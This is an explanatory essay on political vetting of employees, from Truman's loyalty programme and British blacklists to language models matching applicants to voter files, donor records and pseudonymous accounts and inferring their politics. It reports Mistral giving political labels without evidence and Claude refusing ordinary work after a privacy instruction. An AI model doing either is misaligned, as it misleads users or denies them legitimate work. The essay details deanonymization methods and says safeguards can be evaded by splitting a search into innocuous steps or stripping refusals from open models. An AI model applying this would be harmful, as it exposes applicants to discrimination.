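# Language models and the political vetting of job applicants and employees

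## Political vetting before language models

Political vetting means finding out a person's political views, affiliations or activity and using them to decide whether to hire, promote, keep or dismiss that person. Governments have used it to find spies and disloyal officials, and private employers have used it to keep union organizers and radicals out of their workplaces. Vetting used to require investigators, informants and paper files, so few people faced a thorough check. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read, classify and write text on request. They could now do much of the work for very little money. How much difference that makes depends partly on what limited the older schemes.

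An employer who rejects an applicant for sending threats, or for harassing a former colleague online, is judging conduct rather than politics, even if the threats were about an election. For some jobs, it is fair to ask about politics. A candidate for office can reasonably want campaign staff who support her. The contested cases are ordinary jobs, such as nurse, accountant or bricklayer, where how someone votes is little guide to how they will do the work.

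It can be hard to tell from a single post whether someone is expressing an opinion or engaging in misconduct. Suppose an applicant for an accounting job once wrote, "Landlords in this town should be scared of us. Saturday, noon, bring everyone." One recruiter might read this as a threat and another as an ordinary notice for a tenants' rally. It would help to know whether the applicant named anyone, what happened that Saturday, and whether the applicant has a history of intimidating people. It would also help to imagine the same words written about officials who want stricter gun laws. If the recruiter wouldn't mind that version, they are objecting to the applicant's politics, whatever reason they record.

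### The federal loyalty programme

In 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on about two million people, covering every civilian employee of the executive branch and everyone applying to join it. He was responding to the Republicans, who had just won Congress on a campaign about Communists in government. Goldstein (2006), in *Prelude to McCarthyism*, reports that observers then and historians since have thought Truman acted mainly to preempt the new Congress.

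Under *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library), agencies sent the names of all their employees to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which checked them against its records. For applicants, investigators also consulted military intelligence, the House Committee on Un-American Activities, local police, schools, former employers and referees. If these checks turned up "derogatory information" about an applicant's loyalty, a full field investigation had to follow. For existing employees, the head of the department decided how extensively to investigate.

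An employee charged with disloyalty got written notice and a hearing before a board of at least three people from their own department. They could bring a lawyer and could appeal the decision. To recommend dismissal, the board needed "reasonable grounds" for believing the person disloyal. But the FBI could withhold the names of its informants, and according to Goldstein, employees usually received extremely vague charges and never learned who had accused them.

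Truman's order did not define disloyalty. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) uses archival records to reconstruct how the Loyalty Review Board, the programme's appeal body, tried to define the term. The Board told agencies that wanting a different form of government or a different economic system was not disloyal unless the person also favoured unconstitutional means of getting it.

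The boards rarely had evidence of sabotage or spying, so they relied instead on the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations. The Justice Department compiled the list in secret, gave the groups no hearing, and published about 90 names in December 1947. Storrs (2015) writes in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* that the list eventually grew to roughly 280 groups, very few of which did anything illegal. Past involvement in protests or strikes could also be grounds for an investigation, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*.

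The Review Board insisted that membership of a listed group could not by itself prove disloyalty. The Veterans Administration nonetheless fired James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the Second World War, because he had belonged to the Socialist Workers Party a decade earlier. Clay Risen describes the case in a 2025 article that Portside reprinted as *What Happened the Last Time a President Purged the Bureaucracy*. State governments, defence contractors, hotels and other employers soon began using the list too. Storrs cites a 1958 estimate that about a fifth of the US labour force faced some form of loyalty test.

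Counts of the programme's results differ, mostly because they cover different years. For the five and a half years of Truman's version, Risen gives 4.76 million checks and 26,236 FBI investigations, or about one investigation for every 180 checks. After these investigations, 6,828 people resigned or withdrew their applications and the government fired 560, about one for every 8,500 checks. Storrs covers 1947 to 1956, including the period under President Dwight Eisenhower's stricter rules, and counts more than five million workers screened, an estimated 2,700 dismissed and 12,000 resigned. In both counts, several people resigned or withdrew for each one the government dismissed. Some of them would presumably have left anyway, but the investigations probably pushed out more people than the dismissals did.

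The programme never found a spy, although the original worry had some basis. Storrs notes that intelligence files opened in the 1990s show that more than three hundred American Communists, some of them government employees, passed information to the Soviets, chiefly during the war. The programme's failure to find any spies suggests that a list of suspect organizations was a poor way to catch them.

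When Truman lowered the standard of evidence in 1951, at least 2,756 of the roughly 9,300 people whom boards had cleared after a full investigation had their cases reopened. *The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program*, a law-review note from the mid-1950s, examined 51 cases, most of them from the Eisenhower years. Twenty-nine of those employees got their jobs back, after an average of eight and a half months without pay. They received back pay, but the government did not cover their legal fees, which averaged $367. The sample may lean towards the employees' side, since the researchers could not see government files. A federal commission concluded in 1957 that an interview with the employee would have made charges unnecessary in a substantial number of such cases, as Liberman (1958) recounts in *Protection of the National Security and Preservation of Basic American Rights*.

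### The British blacklists

British employers vetted workers privately through the Economic League. In 1919 a group of industrialists and the MP Reginald Hall, a former director of naval intelligence, founded the body that became the League. For decades it kept a list of supposed left-wing troublemakers, and its member companies checked job applicants against the list and often refused to hire those on it. In the late 1980s journalists exposed how poor the League's information was. A parliamentary inquiry followed in 1990, and the League closed in 1993.

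The construction part of the list survived when a new organization, the Consulting Association, took it over. Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League, ran the association from an office in Droitwich. More than forty construction companies each paid £3,000 a year, plus £2.20 for every name they checked. The companies also supplied much of the information in the files. Their managers passed on notes about workers who had organized, gone on strike or complained about safety, and Kerr added press cuttings. Much of this material concerned union activity more than party politics, though the League's idea of subversion had never distinguished between the two.

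The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, raided the premises in 2009 and found files on 3,213 people. The longest, at 49 pages, was on Brian Higgins, a bricklayer and union official who had picketed building sites and been unable to find work from 1981.

It is hard to say how many people lost work because of a wrong entry. A federal employee before a loyalty board at least knew that a case existed, but a bricklayer with a false note on his card got no charge or hearing. To him, repeated rejections would have looked like bad luck, and he could not correct a file he had never heard of. The exposure of the list led to compensation for workers, estimated at between £50 million and £250 million in total, and to regulations in 2010 against blacklisting trade unionists.

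### What kept these schemes small

Reading took a lot of labour, and neither the FBI nor the Consulting Association could have read everything its targets had ever written, even if someone had collected it. According to Storrs, the FBI hired 7,000 more agents to help with the loyalty programme but fully investigated only about half a percent of the people whose names it checked. The Consulting Association was a tiny office with a few thousand files, in an industry that employed around two million people.

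Few people left a written record of their opinions, so investigators relied on membership lists and on what neighbours or a foreman remembered. Storrs describes the typical loyalty charge as a string of individually minor associations dating back to the 1930s. With such thin files, investigators could easily miss someone with real commitments who had joined nothing, or condemn someone for having once joined a suspect committee.

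Political vetting also flagged people through mistaken identity. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* relayed a progress report by Attorney General Tom Clark, in which 6,344 employees out of more than two million had needed further investigation. Forty-four of them only shared a name with a suspect who did not work for the government. The loyalty boards had by then judged 59 employees disloyal, so the mix-ups that the FBI caught were nearly as numerous as the findings of disloyalty. A company paying £2.20 for a quick check against a card index had much less chance of noticing such a mistake.

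Procedure also slowed vetting, at least in Washington. Handler argues that the Review Board's rules on evidence, notice and appeal hindered the fast purge that the system's keenest supporters wanted.

### What language models loosen

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. If a user gives it ten years of someone's posts and asks it to describe the writer's politics, it will usually return a fluent paragraph. The model generates the continuation that its training makes likely, with no record of the writer's beliefs to check it against. The paragraph may read just as smoothly when the posts contain hardly any evidence.

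Of the limits on political vetting, the time and expense of reading are what language models reduce most. Someone who has written 20,000 posts of 30 words each has produced 600,000 words, which would take a person about 40 hours to read at an ordinary pace. A model can process them in minutes, for a small fraction of the reader's wages. An employer can also use a model to search the same posts for views on policing one day and on unions the next, whereas a card index could only show whether a name was on the list.

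Language models only partly solve the problem of thin files. Social media had already added material to them, since millions of people now publish their opinions under their own names, and language models make that material usable. But the file on someone who posts nothing is as thin as it would have been in 1947, and a model that guesses that person's views anyway may do more harm than having no information.

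Language models do least to ease the problem of mistaken identity. They can help compare accounts and records, but two people can still share a name, and a wrong match now comes with a long, persuasive report about somebody else. Models don't change rights to notice, evidence and appeal, which apply only where the law or the employer provides them.

Three statistics help in judging any screening tool. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait. Recall is the share of people with the trait who are flagged. The base rate is how common the trait is in the group being screened, and it matters more than most people expect.

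According to Goldstein, Clark told the commission that designed the loyalty programme that the federal government employed only about two dozen Communists. If that figure was right, a tool that flagged 99% of Communists and 1% of everyone else, run on two million employees, would flag nearly all of the Communists along with about 20,000 other people, giving it a recall of 99% but a precision of about 0.1%.

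If the same tool, with the same error rates, were used to detect a trait that half the workforce has, such as preferring one of two large parties, it would flag 990,000 people correctly and 10,000 wrongly, a precision of 99%. Sorting applicants into left and right is therefore far easier than picking out a rare extremist, though employers would probably find the second easier to defend in public.

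Vetting follows the same steps whatever the trait. Someone identifies the person, gathers material about them, infers their views from it, reports the result and makes a decision. In the loyalty programme, the FBI did most of the gathering and reporting, and the boards weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. In British construction, Kerr kept the files and the companies decided. A mistake in identifying the person affects every later step. Reading the file more carefully would not have helped the 44 federal employees who shared a suspect's name, because the file was about someone else.

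## Matching an applicant to public records and online accounts

An employer usually starts with a name and a résumé. To learn anything about the applicant's politics, the employer has to find other records and accounts and match them to the right person. In the United States, the search can begin with public records, some of which list a person's party.

### Voter files

Each US state keeps a list of its registered voters, called a voter file, and gives copies to at least some outsiders. The file may show the party a person registered with and the elections they voted in, according to *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), a guide from the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports state election offices. The file never shows whom anyone voted for.

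About thirty states record party registration. USAFacts' *How many voters have a party affiliation?* (2026) lists seventeen that do not. Seven are in the South (Texas, Virginia, Tennessee, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and South Carolina) and six in the Midwest (Wisconsin, Michigan, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota and North Dakota). The others are Washington, Montana, Hawaii and Vermont. In November 2026, 42% of registered voters nationally had declared a party. Many voters don't declare one even where they can, and in Arkansas 87% were independent or unaffiliated.

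Some states without party registration record which party's primary a person voted in. Mississippi, for instance, supplies a voting history "with party code". A single primary ballot is weak evidence of a person's politics, because in a county where Republicans win every race, a Democrat who wants a say in who becomes sheriff may well vote in the Republican primary. Someone who has taken the same party's ballot in six primaries in a row is probably a supporter.

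Data firms also fill gaps in their records with guesses. The Independent Voter Project's *Texas* (2024) uses figures from one such firm, L2, which classed 46.5% of the state's voters as Democrats and 38% as Republicans, although Texans don't register with a party. Donald Trump carried Texas by about 14 points the following month. Differences in turnout could explain part of the mismatch, but an employer who bought such party labels would be buying estimates, perhaps without realizing it.

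Voter files are often easy to get. As of July 2026, twenty-one states and Washington, D.C., supplied theirs to practically anyone and restricted only commercial use, according to Ballotpedia's *Twenty-one states and D.C. have open availability of voter files* (2026). The other states limited who could request the file, how it could be used, or both. Thirty states and D.C. charged at most $1,000, and eight states gave the file free to those who qualified.

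State rules on using voter files tend not to mention hiring. In the Election Assistance Commission's table, which dates from January 2023, Arizona and Georgia allow "non-commercial" purposes, New York allows election-related ones, and Florida and Colorado have no stated limit. An employer in New York who used the file to vet an accountant would struggle to show that the purpose was election-related. Georgia's rule is less clear, because a company that looks up one applicant is acting as a business but isn't selling anything. A screening firm, which employers pay to check applicants, would have a weaker case for calling its use non-commercial, because it would be selling what it found.

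### Donation records

A donation ties a person to a particular candidate or cause, so it usually reveals more than a party registration. Federal campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, as the Federal Election Commission (FEC) explains in *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018). Party committees and political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, must do the same for anyone who gives them more than $200 in a calendar year. The FEC publishes the reports within 48 hours, and anyone can search them by name, location, employer and occupation on its *Browse data* page. Since a résumé also lists employers and occupations, these records are unusually easy to match to an applicant.

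Donations below the $200 threshold can still be public. ActBlue and WinRed, the platforms that pass on online donations to Democrats and Republicans, must identify people who give less than that. A nurse who sent $15 to a Senate candidate through one of them may therefore appear in a federal database, next to the name of her hospital. Campaigns & Elections' *Lawsuit Challenges Reporting Requirements for Conduit PACs* describes a suit in Texas that challenges this rule as a violation of a constitutional right to give anonymously.

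The FEC's *Use of contributor information* (2025) restates a federal law that forbids anyone to sell or use donors' details from these reports to solicit contributions or for commercial purposes. A screening firm that looked up applicants for paying clients would probably break this law. In *AO 2021-05*, an advisory opinion, the FEC told a company called Tally Up that it could not match the people on its customized lists to their donation histories to score them. Years earlier, the FEC had sued Legi-Tech, which copied donor information for paying subscribers. Neither case was about hiring, but a screening firm would be doing much the same kind of matching.

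It is unclear whether the ban covers an employer who does the search itself. The FEC has allowed some uses that were neither commercial nor solicitations, and none of the examples in its 2018 guidance deals with job applicants. The ban is also hard to enforce against someone who only reads the records. Campaign committees may include up to ten fictitious donors in each report, so that a mailing to one of them exposes whoever copied the list. This method can't detect an employer who reads an entry and rejects the applicant, because the employer sends no mailing.

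Employers in many other countries can look up much less about an applicant's politics. British voters do not register with a party, so the electoral register does not list party affiliation, and British parties have to name only donors who give thousands of pounds. A British employer would depend mostly on what applicants have written themselves.

### Linking a name to a record

Record linkage means deciding whether entries in two data sources refer to the same person. The software puts names and addresses into a standard form, so that "12 Elm St." and "12 Elm Street" can match, and then compares details such as sex and date of birth. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) uses such software to match people in commercial databases with people in census records.

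Suppose an applicant called Daniel Reyes is registered to vote in a state where 40 registered voters have that name. His graduation year places his age within a five-year band. If voters' ages are spread evenly over 60 years, one in twelve of the other 39 will fall within the same band. He lives in a city with 5% of the state's voters. The number of other people expected to match on every count is

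39 × 5/60 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

There is therefore about an 85% chance that his record is the only one that fits.

That result depends on which details are available. According to the Election Assistance Commission's table, New York and Oklahoma supply name, address and party but not age. Without age, the expected number of other matches rises to almost two. A current street address, however, leaves hardly any doubt about the match.

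The calculation also treats name, age and city as unrelated, although they are often related. If 40% of the people called Daniel Reyes live in his city because a large community settled there, the expected number of other matches is 1.3. Mistaken matches would then tend to affect members of close-knit ethnic communities with common surnames.

Now suppose Reyes is not registered in the state, perhaps because he moved there last month or isn't a citizen. All 40 records belong to other people, and each has the same small chance of fitting his age and city. There is about a 14% chance that exactly one of them fits. In that case, the employer would see a stranger's record as the only one with the right name, age band and city, just as if it were his.

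How often a lone matching record belongs to the wrong person depends on how many of the applicants are registered in the state. If nine in ten are, the match is right about 98% of the time. If only one in ten is, as might happen at a company that recruits mostly from elsewhere, it is right about 40% of the time. A linkage system that reports only how well the details agree won't reflect this difference, because close agreement doesn't show that the applicant has a record there at all.

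### Finding accounts under other names

Many people discuss politics online under pseudonyms. Identifying the person behind such an account is called deanonymization, and it used to require either structured data or hours of work by an investigator.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models for most steps in matching people's posts to profiles. The models extracted identifying details from the posts, such as the writer's location and occupation. The system then searched a large set of profiles for similar ones, compared the best candidates more closely, and either named one or abstained, depending on its confidence.

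The researchers' most relevant test for hiring started from 987 LinkedIn profiles, which are much like résumés. The system tried to find the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after the researchers had removed names and links from the accounts. Among 89,000 candidate accounts, it found about 55% of the right ones at 90% precision, so one in ten of the accounts it named was wrong. With only 1,000 candidates, it found 68%. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack that identified people from their anonymous film ratings, found 0.1% at the same precision.

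They also split Reddit users' comment histories in two, leaving a one-year gap, and tried to match the halves. The system matched 67% of users at 90% precision, compared with 0.4% for the older method. When they tried to match people's comments in a general film forum with the same people's comments in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films, recall fell to 8.5%. It was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts little, or discusses different subjects in different places, is much harder to find.

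In separate tests, the researchers used AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out many steps unaided. They gave an agent edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. They also tried it on interviews with 125 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with redactions. The agent attempted 33 of these and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though nobody outside Anthropic could check for certain.

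These agents started with anonymous text and looked for its author's name, whereas an employer already knows the applicant's name and wants to find what the applicant has written. The LinkedIn test measured this second task, but it was easier than real hiring because the Hacker News users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they presumably weren't trying to hide. The researchers accept that this probably inflates recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also hold for more careful people.

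The more serious difference is that every profile in the test had a matching account, whereas most applicants for most jobs have never posted on Hacker News. In the test, the system found the right account for 55% of people at 90% precision, which means it named a wrong account for about 6%. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them have a Hacker News account. At the same success rate, the system would find 55 of those accounts. If it also named wrong accounts at the same rate across all 1,000 applicants, it would produce about 61 of them, and more than half of its matches would be false.

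The 6% is a guess for people without accounts, and the system could be made stricter. In the Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, a simpler version could still be right about 90% of the people it named, but it would name only 9% of the people who had a match. An employer that wanted few mistakes would therefore miss most accounts, while a less careful one could find more but wouldn't know which were wrong.

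### Evidence from film ratings and phone locations

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2008 attack on film ratings with modern agents. They took 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and gave the agent a few of one person's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time. The older method did well because the data came as a tidy table, unlike social media posts. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only a plain request, while the older method had to be built and tuned.

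The same researchers built a benchmark called InferLink, in which an agent gets two ten-row tables with exactly one person in common. In the version closest to hiring, the user names a target and asks the agent to find that person's anonymous record. Claude 4.5 succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases and GPT-5 in 65% to 95%, depending on the kind of clue. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis of the two tables, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases. A recruiter might therefore receive a match without having asked for one. But matching records in such small tables is far easier than searching a whole website.

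Phone location data can also be used to identify people. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports a test with 43 volunteers in Switzerland, using simulated phone traces around their real homes and workplaces. An agent tried to name each person from the trace and public sources. It named 18 correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. The researchers' own searches suggested that only 25 of the 43 were identifiable. People in a public residential register were easier to find than those with little online presence.

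This too starts with data and works toward a name. An employer already knows where an applicant works and often where they live, so the useful part of a location trace would be the trips in between, such as a visit to a party meeting. Thees and colleagues made up those stops, so their study doesn't show whether such trips would reveal anyone's politics.

None of these three studies examined actual vetting by employers, but they show that the search itself has become cheap. Their success rates may understate what is now possible, because newer models are more capable, or overstate it, because the test conditions were favourable.

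### Where matches go wrong

Impersonation can produce a more convincing false match than a shared name. Someone who sets up a fake account in another person's name will copy that person's photograph, employer and city, and the system will rate the match as more likely because these details agree. Donations can also be made in someone else's name. CDF, a group that monitors elections, alleges in a complaint to the FEC that somebody gave money to ActBlue-affiliated campaigns in the name of a man who would never have supported them. This is only an allegation, but an employer who found such a donation would have little reason to doubt it.

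A correct match can also mislead, because the information may be old. A party registration may date from the applicant's first election, and an account may hold opinions the applicant posted at sixteen. Abandoning an old account gives only partial protection, since Lermen and colleagues could link the earlier and later parts of many Reddit users' histories across a gap of at least a year. Political views often change over ten years, but the hobbies and home towns that help a system make the match may stay the same.

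Some people leave nothing to find because they share an account with a spouse, do not vote or never post. For them, the search should report that it found nothing. Employers cannot infer anything about a person's moderation or loyalty from that result, but they may try to.

The easiest way to catch a wrong match is to ask the applicant whether the account is theirs. The federal commission of 1957 similarly found that an interview could have made many loyalty charges unnecessary. But asking about an account would reveal that the employer had looked for the applicant online. US law puts some duties of accuracy on screening firms, but not on employers who do their own searches.

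### Defences and their limits

States could close their voter files. Most already let some people, usually victims of domestic abuse, hide details such as their address. Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* points out the harm in closing the files altogether, since outsiders use the rolls to check that officials aren't removing eligible voters, and challengers need them to reach the public. Removing only the party column would still allow much of this, though campaigns would object. Voters can also decline to name a party, but in some states they then couldn't vote in that party's primary.

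The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, proposes removing donors' street addresses from public data and identifying only those who give $800 or more. The higher threshold would hide many ordinary donors from employers. Removing addresses would help against harassment but do little to prevent vetting, because the data would still include each donor's name, city, occupation and employer, which also appear on a résumé.

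Websites can limit how fast outsiders download posts and block bulk copying. These measures should hinder anyone who needs to copy a whole site to search it, but they would do less against an employer who uses an AI agent to look up one person at a time.

Companies can train their language models to refuse such requests. When Ko and colleagues added a privacy instruction to InferLink, the success rate with a named target fell to 3% or less for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. But Claude's completion rate on the legitimate task also fell, from 99% to 45%, because it began refusing ordinary work, while GPT-5's fell much less. A determined user can also split the search into summarizing, comparing and ranking, none of which looks suspicious alone. In a blog post about the deanonymization study, Lermen adds that openly released models lack this protection, since users can remove the refusals and nobody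 monitors what they do.

That leaves people to protect themselves by sharing fewer details. The film-forum results suggest that this works, but it is hard to do. People join a forum for nurses or for residents of one town to talk about their jobs and where they live, and much of what could identify them is already online.

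## Inferring political views from what a person writes

Many people write online about cars, recipes or football and never mention a party, so an employer that has found an applicant's account may see no politics in it. Political inference means guessing someone's politics from such posts. Researchers could do this, with some effort, well before they had language models.

In 2013 researchers at the University of Cambridge and Microsoft Research reported that they had predicted personal traits from the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Their statistical models could tell a Republican from a Democrat 85% of the time. The models combined many weak clues from Likes for popular music and television shows, because few Likes revealed a trait directly. Fewer than 5% of the gay users, for instance, had liked anything as obvious as "Gay Marriage". *Parsimonious data* (2017) applied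 the approach to countries with more than two parties, and *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used photographs of faces. Employers could easily obtain such photographs, since LinkedIn profile pictures are public by default.

All these methods had to learn from people whose politics the researchers already knew. An employer would have needed data on thousands of such people, and someone able to train a model on it. A language model needs no such examples, because it has already learned from its general training which tastes and phrases tend to go with which politics. The user can paste in someone's posts and ask about their political views. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models were up to 85% accurate,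 at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time.

The task is easier when an applicant has stated opinions openly, because the model only has to classify them. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) includes a test of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on ready-made political statements. The model correctly classified statements as left or right 98% of the time in one set and 84.5% of the time in another, which came from a survey on the values of Harris and Trump supporters. Unlike those statements, most posts don't express a position.

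### Guessing a party from ordinary conversation

The fullest test of the harder task is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used two groups of people. The first was 3,511 users of Debate.org, a site where two people argue for and against a proposition. These users had named their party on their profiles, and about half were Republicans and half Democrats.

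The second group was 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit profiles don't list a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, received more upvotes than downvotes on average. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from across Reddit and discarded those from the two partisan forums. Since most comments were very short, they combined each person's comments from the same forum into a single text.

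They gave these texts to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. For each text, each model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers reported the results as F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is lower than the ordinary average of precision and recall when a system does well on one and badly on the other. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, for example, the average is 0.60 but F1 is 0.53. Lee and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each party and averaged the two scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on groups of equal size, and a score of 0.8 means that the system was right about roughly four people in five.

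On single texts, the models did only somewhat better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o's guesses were about as good as a coin toss when it gave its lowest confidence rating, but its F1 score was above 0.8 when it gave its highest.

The researchers could therefore do better by combining all of a person's texts. They tried a simple majority vote, an average weighted by confidence, and a vote that counted only the texts sharing that person's highest confidence rating. If someone had twenty texts rated 2 and one rated 5, the last method would ignore the twenty. This method scored best in ten of twelve comparisons and produced the person-level scores in this table.

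| GPT-4o's F1 score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A person, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Lee and colleagues also trained several conventional classifiers on the same data. GPT-4o barely beat the best of these on single non-political texts, scoring 0.619 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.606 against 0.579 on Reddit. When every method combined a Reddit user's non-political texts by simple majority, GPT-4o scored 0.642 and the best classifier 0.619. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.693 only when the researchers used its confidence ratings. They did not do the same for the conventional classifiers, although some of these can produce probabilities that would serve the same purpose. GPT-4o's clearest advantage is that it achieved its scores without any training examples.

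Five of the researchers also guessed the politics of people who had written 50 Reddit comments, to check whether upvoted users in the two partisan forums really shared their forum's politics. They were right 85% of the time on average, and 92% of the time by majority vote. These results don't show that people beat the models, because the comments came from those partisan forums. Nobody tested how well people do on the non-political texts.

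### Topics and words that give people away

Writing on some other subjects was almost as useful for inferring political views as writing about politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from what people wrote about religion and 0.750 from what they wrote about politics. It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, and lower for sports, music, fashion and films. In general, a topic was more useful if its language resembled political language, or if many of the people discussing it also discussed politics.

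GPT-4o and Llama tended to do well or badly on the same topics, with correlations of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the texts. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, but no model can infer political views from a post about a football result if the post contains no sign of them.

The researchers also found that the texts GPT-4o was most confident about contained many obvious words, such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", as well as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Words like "penny", "foods" and "car" appeared in texts it had low confidence about. Democrats wrote about Taylor Swift far more often than Republicans did, so her name alone was a clue. Both sides used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so the model presumably relied on how people wrote about those subjects.

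Some of this "non-political" material came from forums on political subjects. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort Reddit's forums by subject from their descriptions, and they treated everything outside the "Politics" category as general conversation, including forums called FOXNEWS, climateskeptics and MarchAgainstNazis. They recognized the problem and trained another classifier to remove texts that resembled political ones. GPT-4o's score then fell from 0.799 to 0.722 for Reddit users and from 0.685 to 0.670 for Debate.org users. About seven in ten is therefore a better estimate of how often GPT-4o could guess the party of a politically active American from writing that really avoids politics.

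### Moderates, newer models and other countries

Most job applicants are not politically active in this way. Everyone in the Reddit group had won approval in a partisan forum, and everyone on Debate.org had chosen to argue with strangers and state their party publicly. Such people probably hold more consistent opinions than most and express them more often. The models also had to choose one of two parties, so they would have assigned a party even to an applicant who supports neither.

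Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave web-searching models only the X usernames of 1,384 people who had described their own politics in a 2018 survey. The respondents came from several countries, most often Britain. The researchers sorted them into strong liberals, strong conservatives and everyone in between.

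The models did worst on politics of the four traits tested. OpenAI's o3 was right less than half the time. GPT-4o was right more than half the time, clearly better than the one third expected from random guessing among three answers, but it was significantly less accurate about conservatives than about the other two groups. The middle group combined three of the survey's five original answers, so a system that called everybody moderate might also have scored well. The survey was also about seven years old by then, so some of the "mistakes" may have been correct guesses about people who had changed their minds.

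Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 fictitious X accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. The models guessed the politics of the suspended accounts about as well as those of accounts with posts, although only a name and a picture remained visible. The numbers are too small to show much. A model from the French company Mistral also gave answers, which were mostly wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it could not read X accounts. A recruiter who hadn't asked for an explanation would not have known that the political label had no evidence behind it.

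Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem of uneven accuracy. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared nine models on 34 tasks from political science, such as identifying the stance or the topic of a text. The leading models had similar average F1 scores (0.668 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.660 for gpt-5.5 and 0.648 for the best model that ran on a laptop). Scores varied much more between tasks. On those that involved judging a stance, the best model's score ranged from 0.568 to 0.954. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that classifies opinions on one issue accurately will do so on another. Hilbig advises researchers to test any model on 100 to 300 hand-labelled examples, which few recruiters would probably do.

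Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In Hilbig's tests, classifying 16,425 texts cost about $4 with OpenAI's cheapest model and would have cost about $71 with its flagship. At those rates, classifying an applicant's last hundred posts one by one would cost between 2 and 43 cents. The laptop models have no fee per text and leave no record with an outside company.

Gathering the material costs more than reading it. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's name and affiliation, searches the web and assembles a profile for under $3. In a test on 30 volunteers from various occupations, it took about six minutes per person and found an average of 68 correct facts. The volunteers confirmed that 92% of what it reported was correct. But they don't report separately how often the agent was right about politics, and a system that reliably finds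 someone's degree and past employers may be much worse at guessing their vote.

Little evidence comes from outside the United States. Lee and colleagues studied only American users writing in English, and they warn that the clues to a person's politics may differ elsewhere. In a country with six parties in parliament, an employer would learn much less from a correct guess of "left" or "right" than from a correct guess of "Democrat" in the United States.

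### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants for a particular political view, using a system with 80% recall and 80% specificity. The system would flag 80% of the applicants who hold the view and 20% of those who don't. Given the evidence above, these recall and specificity figures are optimistic unless the applicants write openly about politics.

If 300 of 1,000 applicants (30%) hold the view, the system flags 240 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 who don't hold it. Its precision is therefore 240 out of 380, or 63%.

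If only 5% hold the view, it flags 40 of the 50 people who do and 190 of the 950 who don't. Precision falls to 17%, so about five in six of the people it flags don't hold the view. Only the base rate has changed, as in the earlier example about Communists and supporters of a large party.

Measured figures can be similar to these. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* reports that a language model identified Canadian tweets that opposed public health measures in 2020 and 2021 with a recall of 63% and a specificity of 84%. If a system with those error rates judged 1,000 applicants, 5% of whom held the view, it would flag about 32 people correctly and 152 wrongly, which again gives a precision of 17%. The study's human annotators missed slightly more of the opposing tweets than the model did, but their specificity was between 94% and 100%. At 97%, a human reader would wrongly flag fewer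 than 30 of the 950 applicants who did not hold the view.

Those error rates apply to single tweets, and most people have written more than one. Take someone who has posted ten tweets about public health, none of them opposed to the measures. If the model's mistakes were independent, the chance that it would wrongly flag at least one of the ten would be

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

An employer that rejected anyone with even one flagged post would reject most people who write often about the subject, whatever their views. Combining the evidence from all of a person's posts, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

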